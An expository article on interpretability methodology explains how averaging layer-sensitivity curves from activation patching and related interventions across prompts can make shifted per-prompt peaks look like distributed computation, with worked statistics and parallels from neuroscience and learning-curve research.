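# Averaged layer-sensitivity curves and prompt-specific peaks: telling distributed computation from an averaging artifact

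## What a layer-sensitivity curve is and what a plateau is taken to show

A large language model predicts the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. To find where in the stack a model does a particular job, such as recalling a fact or picking a tool, researchers can interfere with each layer in turn and measure how much the output changes. A layer-sensitivity curve plots the size of that change against the layer. The curve from a single prompt is noisy, so researchers usually average the curves from many prompts.

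Some averaged curves have one sharp peak, while others have a plateau, a run of neighbouring layers with about the same, clearly non-zero effect. A plateau is commonly taken to show that the model spreads the computation over all of those layers, and it may well do so. But averaging can also produce a plateau when each prompt depends on only a few layers, provided those layers differ from prompt to prompt.

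### Inside a layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. Every layer then computes two things for each token and adds both to that token's vector. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, in most language models only from earlier ones. The MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron", a small neural network) works on each token's vector by itself. If $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $t$ after layer $l$, then

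$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The running sum $h$ is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate, which does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer actively deletes it. The state at layer 30 therefore still includes what layer 5 added, which explains a good deal about the shapes of the curves below.

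### Four ways to intervene

The bluntest intervention is to set the output of an MLP, an attention part or a whole layer to zero, or replace it with its average over a dataset, and see how the model's behavior changes. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) did this at different depths and counted language symptoms like those that follow brain injury. Damage to early layers did the most harm on average, and damage past about 70% of the model's depth had almost no effect.

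A researcher can also measure an effect by restoring a clean state. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and stores its internal states, runs it on a corrupted version of the prompt so that it loses the answer, then repeats the corrupted run with one stored state put back. The effect is how much of the original answer returns. Copying states between runs is called activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) popularized one form of it, causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Removal and restoration can give different results because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, breaking a component tests whether the model needs it, while restoring one tests whether it is enough. If either of two components can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, yet restoring either brings the answer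 back.

A third method adds a steering vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream at one layer, so that $h^{(l)}$ becomes $h^{(l)} + \alpha v$. The vector is often a difference between the model's average states on two kinds of example. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from two or three requests per tool. Across eight models, they switched the call to a chosen tool in 56–78% of the tool pairs they tested. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measure the effect on one prompt by trying seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitting a line to the gap in log-probability between the wanted and the unwanted answer. They call the slope of that line steerability.

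Editing weights is the only one of the four interventions that changes the model permanently. The researcher alters the parameters of one layer until the model gives a new answer, then checks whether the change carries over to rewordings and leaves other facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning (further training) on single layers across GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, and got the best results at layer 1. But their restoration experiments on the same model pointed to the middle layers. A layer-sensitivity curve thus depends on both the model and the intervention, and a curve from one kind of intervention is poor evidence about another.

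### From one prompt to an average

Let $s_i(l)$ be the effect of intervening at layer $l$ on prompt $i$. Depending on the study, the unit is a change in probability, a change in log-probability or the share of the lost answer that comes back. Holding the prompt fixed and varying $l$ gives the per-prompt curve. With $n$ prompts, the averaged curve is

$$\bar{s}(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(l).$$

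The mean at layer $l$ is useful because it estimates the effect to expect from intervening there on a prompt drawn from the same collection. Heimersheim and Nanda write that patching results do not extend beyond the prompts used to produce them. Because the mean is taken separately at each layer, however, it does not show which prompts had high values at which layers.

The shape a per-prompt curve can take depends on how much of the model's state the researcher changes. Changing the attention output at one layer alters only that sublayer's own contribution. The resulting curve can be narrow, high at the few layers that produce the effect and near zero elsewhere. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) patched attention outputs at the last token in six vision-language models to find which layers determine whether the output follows the image or knowledge learned in training. In every model, the effect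 was concentrated in a compact band of middle-to-upper layers, whose depth varied with the model's design.

Replacing the residual stream itself is different, because the replacement includes everything that earlier layers have added. At a single token, the resulting curve is usually a step. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped the names in a prompt and then restored the original states at the name tokens, one layer at a time. This recovered 0.93 of the model's margin for the correct answer at layer 12, 0.90 at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about zero at layer 24. By the time the curve has fallen, attention has carried what the decision needs from the names to other tokens, so restoring the states at the names has little effect. At the last token of a prompt, the curve steps up instead. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which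 averaged over 160 pairs of prompts, the effect at that token was at its maximum from about layer 20 onwards. The edge is the informative part of such a curve. The high, flat stretch marks the layers at which the information is present at that token, which may be long after the model computed it.

Replacing the residual stream at every token always gives a flat curve, with no edge. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying all positions of one layer from a second run, on an input of the same length, has exactly the effect of replacing the whole input, because later layers receive no other input. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran this kind of test on TabPFN-2.5, an 18-layer transformer that predicts values in tables. They recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer and called that consistent with "a highly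 distributed representation". Every layer does hold enough information for the prediction, but a model that did all its computation in layer 3 would give the same flat curve. This kind of plateau is therefore not evidence of distributed computation, and it can appear without averaging over prompts. Plateaus are harder to interpret when the intervention could have given a narrow curve.

### Reading a location from an average: factual recall

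In the best-known example, Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL completes statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They collected 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject (here, "The Space Needle"), which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored internal states one at a time and averaged the effect over all the statements.

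Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject had its largest average effect, 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs alone at that token had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs alone. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact while the model processes the end of the subject's name. They chose layer 18 for their weight-editing method, ROME, because it was the centre of the averaged MLP effect.

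"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports that restoring the output of one MLP at a time did almost nothing, and takes this to suggest that the decisive information accumulates across layers. Its MLP curve therefore comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. A window that wide itself broadens the curve. The paper also conjectures that any one of the middle MLP layers could equally well store any given fact.

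Their appendix gives two numbers that bear on whether the prompts peak at the same layer. When the layer that best restores the answer at the last subject token is chosen separately for each statement, the scores average 19.5%, while the averaged curve peaks at only 15.0%. (The 8.7 points in the main text would put that peak nearer 17%, which doesn't match the appendix but still leaves a gap.) If all 1,000 statements peaked at the same layer, the two numbers would be equal, so at least some must peak at different layers. The gap doesn't show how far apart the peaks are, and some of it must be noise, because the largest of 48 noisy measurements tends to be too high.

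Individual statements also differed from the average in other ways. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive word was "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" had little effect. A statement like this only lowers a curve averaged at the last subject token.

In a follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used an averaged trace to select a range of layers instead of a single layer. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they identified the MLPs of layers 3 to 8 as jointly responsible for recall and divided each edit about equally among those six MLPs.

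### Three explanations for one plateau

The inference in question is from "the averaged curve is high and level from layer $a$ to layer $b$" to "the model spreads this computation over layers $a$ to $b$". Looser versions start from other summaries of the same measurements. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares models by how well patching transfers a task from one prompt format to another. Mean recovery was 0.275–0.295 in the Llama models and 0.101 in a Gemma model, and the paper suggests that Gemma distributes the effect across layers while Llama concentrates it. But that mean covers every layer as well as every case, so either narrower peaks or a more diffuse effect would lower it. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found an averaged patching effect close to zero at all depths in LLaMA-2 13B, but cautions that this does not establish distributed processing, because the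 protocol might have missed a localized site.

At least three kinds of per-prompt curves can average to a plateau. Each prompt may have a broad curve, in which case the effect is distributed and the average represents each prompt well. Each prompt may instead have a narrow curve that peaks at a different depth, which is the case of shifted peaks. Ten prompts that each respond with strength 1 at only one layer, a different one for each prompt, average to 0.1 across ten layers, and so do ten prompts that each respond with strength 0.1 at all ten. Or the prompts may fall into a few groups, each with a shared peak depth, and the groups' peaks may be close enough together to merge in the average. Results from Gupta and colleagues hint at this third pattern, though across tasks rather than groups of prompts. When they removed single attention heads from TabPFN, the largest effect came from a head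 in layer 0 on a task with three input features and from a head in layer 16 on a task with fifty. The two effects were nearly equal in size, though the second task also had a smaller peak at layer 0.

If the effect is distributed, steering a model away from harmful behaviour should work about equally well at any layer on the plateau, for every prompt. If the effect instead peaks at different layers for different prompts, steering at the layer with the best average may barely affect most prompts. Gadgil and colleagues found that the best steering layer does vary from input to input, so a safety measure that looks adequate on average could fail on a large share of the cases it was meant for.

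Both explanations can be true at once. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced 2,000 facts individually in each of two models. For each fact, they searched for a set of layers that was sufficient to process the subject and from which no layer could be removed without losing the answer. These sets averaged 5.9 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as a layer, and many skipped layers in between. So a single fact usually needs several layers. The subject's representation became sufficient at layer 4.6 on average in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, but for some facts this happened only at layer 15 or even 20. The same data therefore contain both breadth within a prompt and a shift between prompts. However, the search checks only whether the right answer survives, so it identifies the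 required layers for each fact but doesn't measure how much each one contributes.

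## Working out what an averaged curve can and cannot reveal

The width of an averaged curve depends on the width of the per-prompt curves and on the spread of their peak depths. Each contribution is easiest to work out when every prompt's curve has the same shape and only the peak depth differs.

### Narrow curves at different depths

Let $g$ be the shared shape, centred on zero, and let $c_i$ be the peak depth of prompt $i$, so that $s_i(l) = g(l - c_i)$. If a share $p(c)$ of the prompts peak at layer $c$, the averaged curve is

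$$\bar{s}(l) = \sum_c p(c)\, g(l - c).$$

The averaged curve is the sum of copies of $g$, one placed at each layer and scaled by the share of prompts that peak there. This sum is the convolution of $g$ with $p$.

Its effect on width is simple. Divide a curve by its total so that its values add up to 1, and take the standard deviation of the resulting distribution over layers as the curve's width. Drawing a layer at random from the averaged curve is then the same as drawing a prompt's peak depth and adding a random offset drawn from $g$. The variances of independent quantities add, so

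$$W^2 = w^2 + \sigma_c^2$$

where $W$ is the width of the averaged curve, $w$ is the width of each per-prompt curve and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the peak depths. The averaged curve gives only $W$. If $W$ is 5 layers, the prompts might all peak together with curves 5 layers wide. They might equally have curves 3 layers wide and peak depths with a standard deviation of 4.

The curves don't have to be identical for a version of this to hold. As long as no effect is negative, $W^2$ equals the average squared width of the per-prompt curves plus the variance of their centres, with each prompt weighted by its total effect. A narrow averaged curve is therefore informative, because neither term can be larger than the sum: the prompts that contribute most of the effect must have narrow curves at similar depths. Only a wide average is ambiguous. (Negative effects spoil the rule, since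 they can cancel positive ones and make the average look narrower than it should.)

A tracing window adds a third term to $W^2$. If the effects of separate layers were additive, the ten-layer window that Meng and colleagues used would contribute 8.25, enough to make an effect confined to one layer look 2.9 layers wide. This estimate is rough, because their single-layer results suggest that the effects are not additive.

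Neuroscientists have had to separate the same two widths. Some cells in the hippocampus fire at a particular delay after an event, and earlier studies that averaged over trials found that cells with longer delays fired for longer. Averaging could produce this result if the delay varied more from trial to trial in those cells. Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022), in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, fitted a model to 131 such cells in rats, with one parameter for the width of firing within a trial and another for the variation of its centre across trials. Both grew with the delay. So averaging probably accounted for some of the earlier result, but cells with longer delays also fired for longer within single trials.

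### An example with 32 layers

Take an invented model with 32 layers and a large set of prompts. Each prompt has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a height of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 layers:

$$s_i(l) = 0.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(l - c_i)^2}{2 \times 1.5^2}\right).$$

The effect is 0.8 at the peak, 0.64 one layer away, 0.33 at two layers, 0.11 at three and 0.02 at four. The peaks are spread evenly over the 17 layers from 8 to 24.

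The prompts' peaks are spread evenly over 17 layers centered on layer 16, so the average at layer 16 is the sum of one whole curve's values divided by 17, or 3.008/17 = 0.177. The sum is nearly the same for every layer from 11 to 21, where the average stays between 0.175 and 0.177. The average falls to 0.112 at layers 8 and 24 and to 0.03 at layers 6 and 26. (Treating depth as continuous makes the range 16 layers long instead of 17, and the plateau 0.188.) The peak depths have a variance of 24 and each curve has a variance of 2.25, so the averaged curve has a width of $\sqrt{26.25}$, or 5.1 layers, more than three times the width of any single prompt's curve.

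Hardly any prompts have an effect near 0.18 at layer 16. Of every seventeen prompts, ten peak at least four layers away and have an effect of 0.02 or less at layer 16, while five have an effect of 0.33 or more there.

Now suppose that every prompt in a second set has a curve identical to the first set's average, with a flat effect of about 0.18 across the middle layers and the same shoulders at either end. The effect in this second set is distributed, but the two sets have the same average at every layer. Any statistic computed only from the averaged curve, such as its height, flatness, width or area, is therefore the same for both sets. Collecting more prompts does not help, because the two averages are also equal in the limit.

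An even spread of peak depths can produce a plateau, but so can some much less even distributions. Six equal groups of prompts with peaks three layers apart would give an average that varies by only about 2% between layers in the middle of the range. If the peak depths followed a bell curve, the average would be a rounded hump. A plateau is therefore some evidence about how peak depths are distributed, if we already know that the per-prompt curves are narrow.

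### Steps at different depths

Replacing the residual stream at a single token usually gives a step, so its average needs a separate calculation. Suppose that the effect at the last token of prompt $i$ is zero before layer $c_i$ and $h$ from that layer onwards. At layer $l$ the average is $h$ times the share of prompts that have already stepped:

$$\bar{s}(l) = h\,F(l), \qquad F(l) = \sum_{c \le l} p(c).$$

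$F$ is the cumulative distribution of the step depths. If those depths are spread evenly over layers 8 to 24 and $h$ is 0.8, the average rises linearly by 0.047 per layer, although no single prompt's curve does. Where the steps go down, as they do at an early token, the average falls linearly.

If we know that every prompt has a step of the same height, the slope of the averaged ramp at each layer gives the share of prompts that step there. For example, if the falling restoration figures in *Deneb-Vritra* were an average of equal, sharp steps, about 37% of the prompts would have stepped between layers 15 and 16 and another 42% between layers 16 and 20. But if the information moved gradually in every prompt, the same figures would describe each prompt's own decline. We can't tell from the average alone which reading is correct.

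Neuroscientists have long disputed what one averaged curve shows about single trials. Averaged over many trials, the firing of certain neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys ramps up as the animal makes a decision, and many researchers took the ramp for a gradual build-up of evidence. Latimer and colleagues argued in 2015 that on single trials the firing rate jumps once, at a time that varies between trials. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) replied in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making”* that this conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when the animal was accumulating evidence, and that the stepping model explained existing data less well. Single-trial data alone therefore did not settle the dispute. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed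 movements* reports a similar difficulty with dopamine signals. Its statistical models classified about half of the single trials as ramps and half as steps, so the paper had to use other evidence to argue for ramps.

Better measurements of each trial eventually helped. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* describes simultaneous recordings from hundreds of neurons. Combining them gave a much clearer signal for each decision, and that signal looked like a noisy drift, as the accumulation theory predicts. Similarly, per-prompt curves for language models are not enough if each one is too noisy to classify.

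### What separates the two cases

The two sets of prompts in the 32-layer example have the same average effect at each layer but vary around it by very different amounts. For the prompts with shifted peaks, the squared effects at layer 16 average 0.100. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.031, leaves a variance of 0.069, or a standard deviation of 0.26 around a mean of 0.18. If every prompt has the same flat curve, the standard deviation is zero apart from measurement noise.

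A second difference is how the effects at two layers vary together. When the peaks are narrow, a prompt with a large effect at layer 12 has almost none at layer 20, and vice versa. The product of the two effects averages 0.0001, while the product of their means is 0.0312, so the covariance is −0.031. Dividing this by the variance of 0.069 gives a correlation of −0.45. If the curves are flat, the correlation is about zero when they differ only by independent noise, and positive when some prompts respond more strongly than others.

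The correlation also changes with the distance between the layers, which gives some idea of how wide the per-prompt curves are:

| Distance between two plateau layers | Correlation across prompts (shifted peaks) |
|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.85 |
| 2 layers | 0.48 |
| 3 layers | 0.08 |
| 4 layers | −0.21 |
| 6 layers | −0.43 |
| 8 layers | −0.45 |

Wider curves would keep the correlation positive over a greater distance. A negative correlation between two layers does not by itself show that the peaks are narrow. Suppose half the prompts have a flat effect over layers 8 to 15 and the other half over layers 16 to 23. Layers 12 and 20 are then perfectly negatively correlated, although each prompt uses eight layers. But layers 8 and 15 are perfectly positively correlated, which narrow peaks could not produce. Here, clustering the prompts by curve shape would be more useful than looking for sharp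 peaks.

A weak negative correlation between layers does not rule out narrow peaks either. If each prompt responded at a single layer and the 17 layers were equally common, the correlation between any two layers would be only −1/16, or about −0.06. The standard deviation across prompts at each layer would be four times the mean, which is a clearer sign of narrow peaks, so it makes sense to calculate both the correlation and the standard deviation.

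The standard deviation across prompts is even more important for step curves. A prompt that has stepped up by layer 12 is still up at layer 20, so shifted steps produce a positive correlation between those layers, 0.36 in the evenly spread case. If every prompt shared the same ramp, the standard deviation would be near zero, whereas sharp steps of height 0.8 give a standard deviation of 0.4 about halfway up the averaged ramp.

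Churchland, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Variance as a Signature of Neural Computations during Decision Making*, took a similar approach to neurons in the parietal cortex. They divided the variance of spike counts into two components to find computations that average firing rates could not reveal. In both settings the evidence is in the unaveraged data, so a study that has measured an effect for every prompt at every layer can report the standard deviations and correlations without running the model again.

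### When some prompts respond more strongly than others

Real prompts differ in how strongly they respond to an intervention overall, and this can hide the negative correlation. A prompt that responds strongly tends to have higher values than one that responds weakly at every layer where the intervention has any effect, which pushes the correlation upwards.

Suppose that in the 32-layer example, half the prompts respond at half strength and the other half at one and a half times the original strength, regardless of their peak depth. The averaged curve does not change, but the correlation between layers 12 and 20 weakens from −0.45 to −0.33 because the variance at each layer has grown. If each prompt also has a small effect of 0.2 at every layer, underneath its peak and scaled along with it, the correlation becomes −0.03. With an effect of 0.3 it becomes +0.13, and someone looking only at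 the sign would conclude that the prompts share one broad curve. They do share a broad component in this version, but each also has a sharp peak at its own depth, which the correlation no longer shows.

The remedy is to scale the curves first by dividing each prompt's curve by its own total. This removes the differences in strength, and in both versions of the example it brings the correlation back to −0.45. Scaling also makes the standard deviation easier to interpret. Flat curves could have a standard deviation of 0.26 if their overall strengths varied enough, but after scaling they would coincide apart from noise, and the standard deviation would drop to the noise level.

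Scaling every curve to the same total has two side effects. First, a high value at one layer has to be offset by lower values elsewhere, so even pure noise gives slightly negative correlations between layers. Over 32 layers these average −1/31, or about −0.03, so it is better to compare results with that figure than with zero. A correlation of −0.45 is far below it, but the −0.06 that single-layer peaks can produce is close to it. Second, when the intervention does almost nothing on a prompt, dividing by a total near zero magnifies the noise. It is better to leave such prompts out and report how many there were.

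### Narrow confidence bands and stable bootstraps

Papers often put a confidence band around an averaged curve. The band estimates how far the mean might move with a different sample of prompts. For 1,000 prompts with shifted peaks, the standard error on the plateau is $0.262/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.008, and the 95% band runs from about 0.16 to 0.19. With 10,000 prompts the band would be about a third as wide, even though individual prompts would vary as much as before.

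A bootstrap has the same limitation. The researcher draws prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, recalculates the averaged curve, and repeats this hundreds of times. Each resample contains prompts that peak all over layers 8 to 24 in roughly the original proportions, so the plateau reappears almost every time. It would reappear just as reliably if the effect were distributed. (If a paper gives the band for a plain mean and the number of prompts, a reader can work backwards. Dividing the half-width by 1.96 and multiplying by the square root of the number of prompts recovers the standard deviation between prompts, and that does bear on the question.)

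Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one such test in *StateSwap*. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions in two ways, requesting either the correct options or the wrong ones, and added an untrained token to the end of each prompt. They then looked for the layers where the hidden state at that token differed most between the two versions. Using 50 questions, they identified layers 11 to 20 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and later swapped states between the two versions in those layers.

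To check the choice, they recalculated the profile in 500 bootstrap resamples drawn from 1,000 examples, using two variants of the score. The ten highest-scoring layers were 11 to 20 under the first variant. The second gave the same set, except that layer 9 replaced layer 15. Its ten highest scores lay between 0.75 and 0.90, with 95% intervals 0.12 to 0.15 wide. The top layer was 12 under one variant and 19 under the other, so the test supports the region much better than it supports any single layer within it.

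This is good evidence that a new sample of questions would point to the same region, which is what Gao and colleagues wanted to establish. It does not show whether the two versions of a single question differ across all ten layers or only at a few that vary from question to question. The profile measures how well the hidden states separate and involves no intervention, so it is not a layer-sensitivity curve. It also summarizes all the questions at once, using a score based on Cohen's $d$, the mean difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across questions. Variation between questions therefore affects the score only by lowering it. In the 32-layer example, shifted peaks would give a $d$ of 0.177/0.262, or about 0.67, all along the plateau, and flat curves with enough noise would give the same value.

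Learning curves can also be misleading despite a convincing confidence band. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* describes a mean curve for 20 subjects, calculated with a moving window and plotted with 95% confidence intervals, that rose smoothly. The window ran across the breaks between training sessions and hid the effects of those breaks. *The mean as a multilevel issue* argues more generally that careless use of the mean can make behavioural data look more stable and reliable than they are.

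### Group learning curves in psychology

Psychologists recognized this problem long before language models existed. A typical learning experiment plots average performance against the amount of practice, and the average usually improves gradually. In the 1930s, according to Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) in *Slow or sudden*, Krechevsky insisted that valid information about behaviour had to come from studying "the actual individual as an individual". Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, summarize William Estes's 1956 warning that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves, so averaged data generally cannot show the form of the individual ones.

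Smith and Ell illustrate the warning with 50 simulated learners who each jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at a different time, so their average accuracy rises gradually. Smith and Ell also examined records of real people learning a simple rule. When they lined up the records at the moment each person succeeded, accuracy rose by about 0.4 from one block of six trials to the next.

Estes also worked out when averaging preserves a function's form. His rule of thumb, given in the textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, is that it does so if each parameter stands alone or multiplies a quantity that depends only on the horizontal variable. Straight lines and quadratics meet this condition, but an exponential $a + be^{-cx}$ does not if $c$ differs between people, because $c$ is inside the exponent. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023)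 notes that averaging exponentials tends to produce a power function rather than another exponential.

The rule also applies to the Gaussian curves in the 32-layer example. Height multiplies the whole curve, so if prompts differed only in height, the average would keep the shape of the individual curves. Peak depth and width are inside the exponential, so variation in either changes the average's shape.

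The largest test of the idea is *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015), which analysed 25,280 individual learning curves from Lumosity, an online brain-training service. The curves came from four tasks and had 500 scores each. The average curve for each task fitted a single power law almost perfectly, with $R^2$ above 0.99, and every model-selection method in the paper selected a single law. The averages were very precise because they included so many people, but they showed no sign of any other pattern.

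Individual curves fitted better as two or more power laws joined end to end. After Donner and Hardy subtracted the estimated measurement noise, a single law explained 85.97% of the variance in individual scores and the piecewise version 90.74%. Performance dropped at 78% of the joins, but in over 80% of cases the new piece overtook the old one within 50 exercises. They interpret the joins as changes of strategy, which averaging smoothed out because people changed at different times. An average can therefore be misleading about the mechanism even when it approximates individual curves fairly well. Here the single law was a fair description of most individuals, and the piecewise version removed only about a third of the variance that the single law left unexplained.

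Individual curves can also mislead. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, weighed the danger of relying on averages against that of relying on individual fits. Donner and Hardy had this problem with individual fits when they tested their methods on simulated learners. Using one standard criterion for choosing the number of pieces, they found extra pieces in 48% of the curves that had only one. With a stricter rule, they reduced this to 18% but missed the joins in 22% of the curves that had them. Noise can produce a sharp peak in a flat layer-sensitivity curve, just as it can add a second piece to a smooth learning curve.

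## Measuring one curve for each prompt

Two researchers studying the same prompt on the same model can get different curves, one with a sharp peak and the other with a plateau, because the shape also depends on how they measure it. The choice of method matters more for single prompts than for averages. If a method distorts some prompts' curves more than others, the prompts can seem to differ when the difference comes from the method.

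### The tracing window

Suppose one layer alone supplies the answer to a prompt. A researcher who restores ten neighbouring layers at a time gets the answer back whenever the ten include that layer. This happens at ten positions of the window, so a single layer produces a plateau ten layers wide. If the effects of layers added up, the same window would about double the width of each prompt's curve in the 32-layer example.

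Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the summed effects of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored several MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, then restored the same layers one at a time and summed the effects. The joint restoration peaked 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that a window may keep corrupted information out of the layers it covers, or that several layers may do something together that none can do alone. They advise trying single layers first and using a window only if the single-layer effects are small.

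A window can also move a peak, because it is cut short near the first and last layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J with windows of several sizes. With a ten-layer window, the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This favours layer 5 over the four layers before it, and many facts appeared to peak there or, for the same reason, at layer 24. With smaller windows, these clusters moved outwards to layers 1 and 28.

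Hase and colleagues used a five-layer window for most of their work. They called a fact's curve concentrated if no more than three layers, besides the one at the peak, reached half of the curve's maximum. Only 74 of the 652 facts (11%) qualified, but this is weak evidence about how many layers a fact needs, because even a fact that depended on exactly one layer would usually fail the test. A five-layer window gives such a fact the same high value at five positions, so four layers besides the peak would reach half the maximum.

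### Corrupting the prompt

Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, but a researcher can instead replace it with a similar one, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The averaged curve for GPT-2 XL had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave the sharper peak instead, by up to a factor of four. So no standard correction would turn one kind of curve into the other.

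They recommend swapping where possible, because noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. Some of their evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A group of attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part) called name movers copy the right name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After a swap of names, they worked the same way with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John", which showed that the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

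The result also depends on which token the researcher corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name movers, which are in layers 9 and 10. When they corrupted the first two names instead, most of their methods detected all three, but none detected a group of earlier heads that the name movers depend on.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing "The Colosseum" with "The Louvre" traces how the model handles the landmark, while changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces how it chooses which attribute to recall. If a dataset mixes the two kinds of replacement, the peaks of the per-prompt curves may differ in depth for that reason alone. Using one kind of replacement throughout avoids this. Trying two or three different replacements on a sample of prompts would also show whether each prompt's peak stays at the same depth.

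### Optimal ablation

A better corruption can make the window unnecessary. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that overwriting part of a model's state deletes information about the real input and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing low, they overwrite with a constant vector, trained so that the model performs as well as it can without the deleted information. On the John-and-Mary task, replacing the median component this way had only 11.1% of the effect of setting it to zero.

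They then used the method for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a constant instead of adding noise. They trained the constant on 60% of their prompts and tested it on the rest. Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone, at the last token of the prompt, recovered more than 8% of the lost probability, far more than any other single layer. The results for five-layer windows showed that noise had flattened the curve. The peak was 42.6% with the constant, for layers 30 to 34, and 20.2% with noise. The average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

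Some of the extra height comes from the training, since Li and Janson trained the constant to maximize restoration. The low values at layers 15 to 23 are harder to explain that way. A five-layer window would also have merged layers 30, 32 and 34 into one hump. These values are still averages over prompts, so each fact may use all three layers, or different facts may use different ones.

### Probability or logit difference

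Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Researchers measure an effect either as a change in the probability of the right answer or as a change in the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree, because effects inside the model mostly add up in logits. An increase of 2 in a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

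This can change the width of a curve. Take an invented prompt with only two possible answers, where restoring the best layer raises the logit difference by 4 and the effect falls by 1 with each layer away from it. The probability curve depends on how much damage the corruption did:

| Distance from the peak | Change in logit difference | Change in probability, starting from 2% | Change in probability, starting from 50% |
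|---|---|---|---|
| 0 layers | 4 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 layer | 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 layers | 1 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Both probability curves have the same height, but the one starting from 2% has a sharp peak and the one starting from 50% is close to a plateau. A set of prompts with identical logit curves could therefore appear to contain both concentrated and distributed effects.

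Measuring probability can also hide layers that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run gives that answer a probability of 0.03, no intervention can lower it by more than 0.03. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed a head that works against the right name when they measured probability in one experiment, but they detected it with the logit difference.

The logit difference can also rise when an intervention merely damages the model. The corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer, so damage tends to lower that answer's logit, and the resulting rise in the difference looks like recovery of the right answer. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

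### Combining the tokens

Restoring states one at a time gives a value for every layer at every token, but a layer-sensitivity curve has only one value per layer. Hase and colleagues take the highest value across tokens at each layer. This captures the effect at the decisive token even when a researcher would have picked a different one, as in the "Mitsubishi Electric" prompt. But it can combine two different stages of the computation into one curve. When a researcher replaces the residual stream, the effect at the subject falls at about the depth where the effect at the last token rises. The maximum follows the subject's curve and then the last token's, so it may stay high from the first layer to the last even if the information moved between tokens at just one or two layers.

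Noise also biases the maximum upward. If ten tokens have no real effect, the highest of their noisy values will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and with twenty tokens it will be about 1.9. Long prompts therefore have a higher baseline than short ones, and their curves look flatter.

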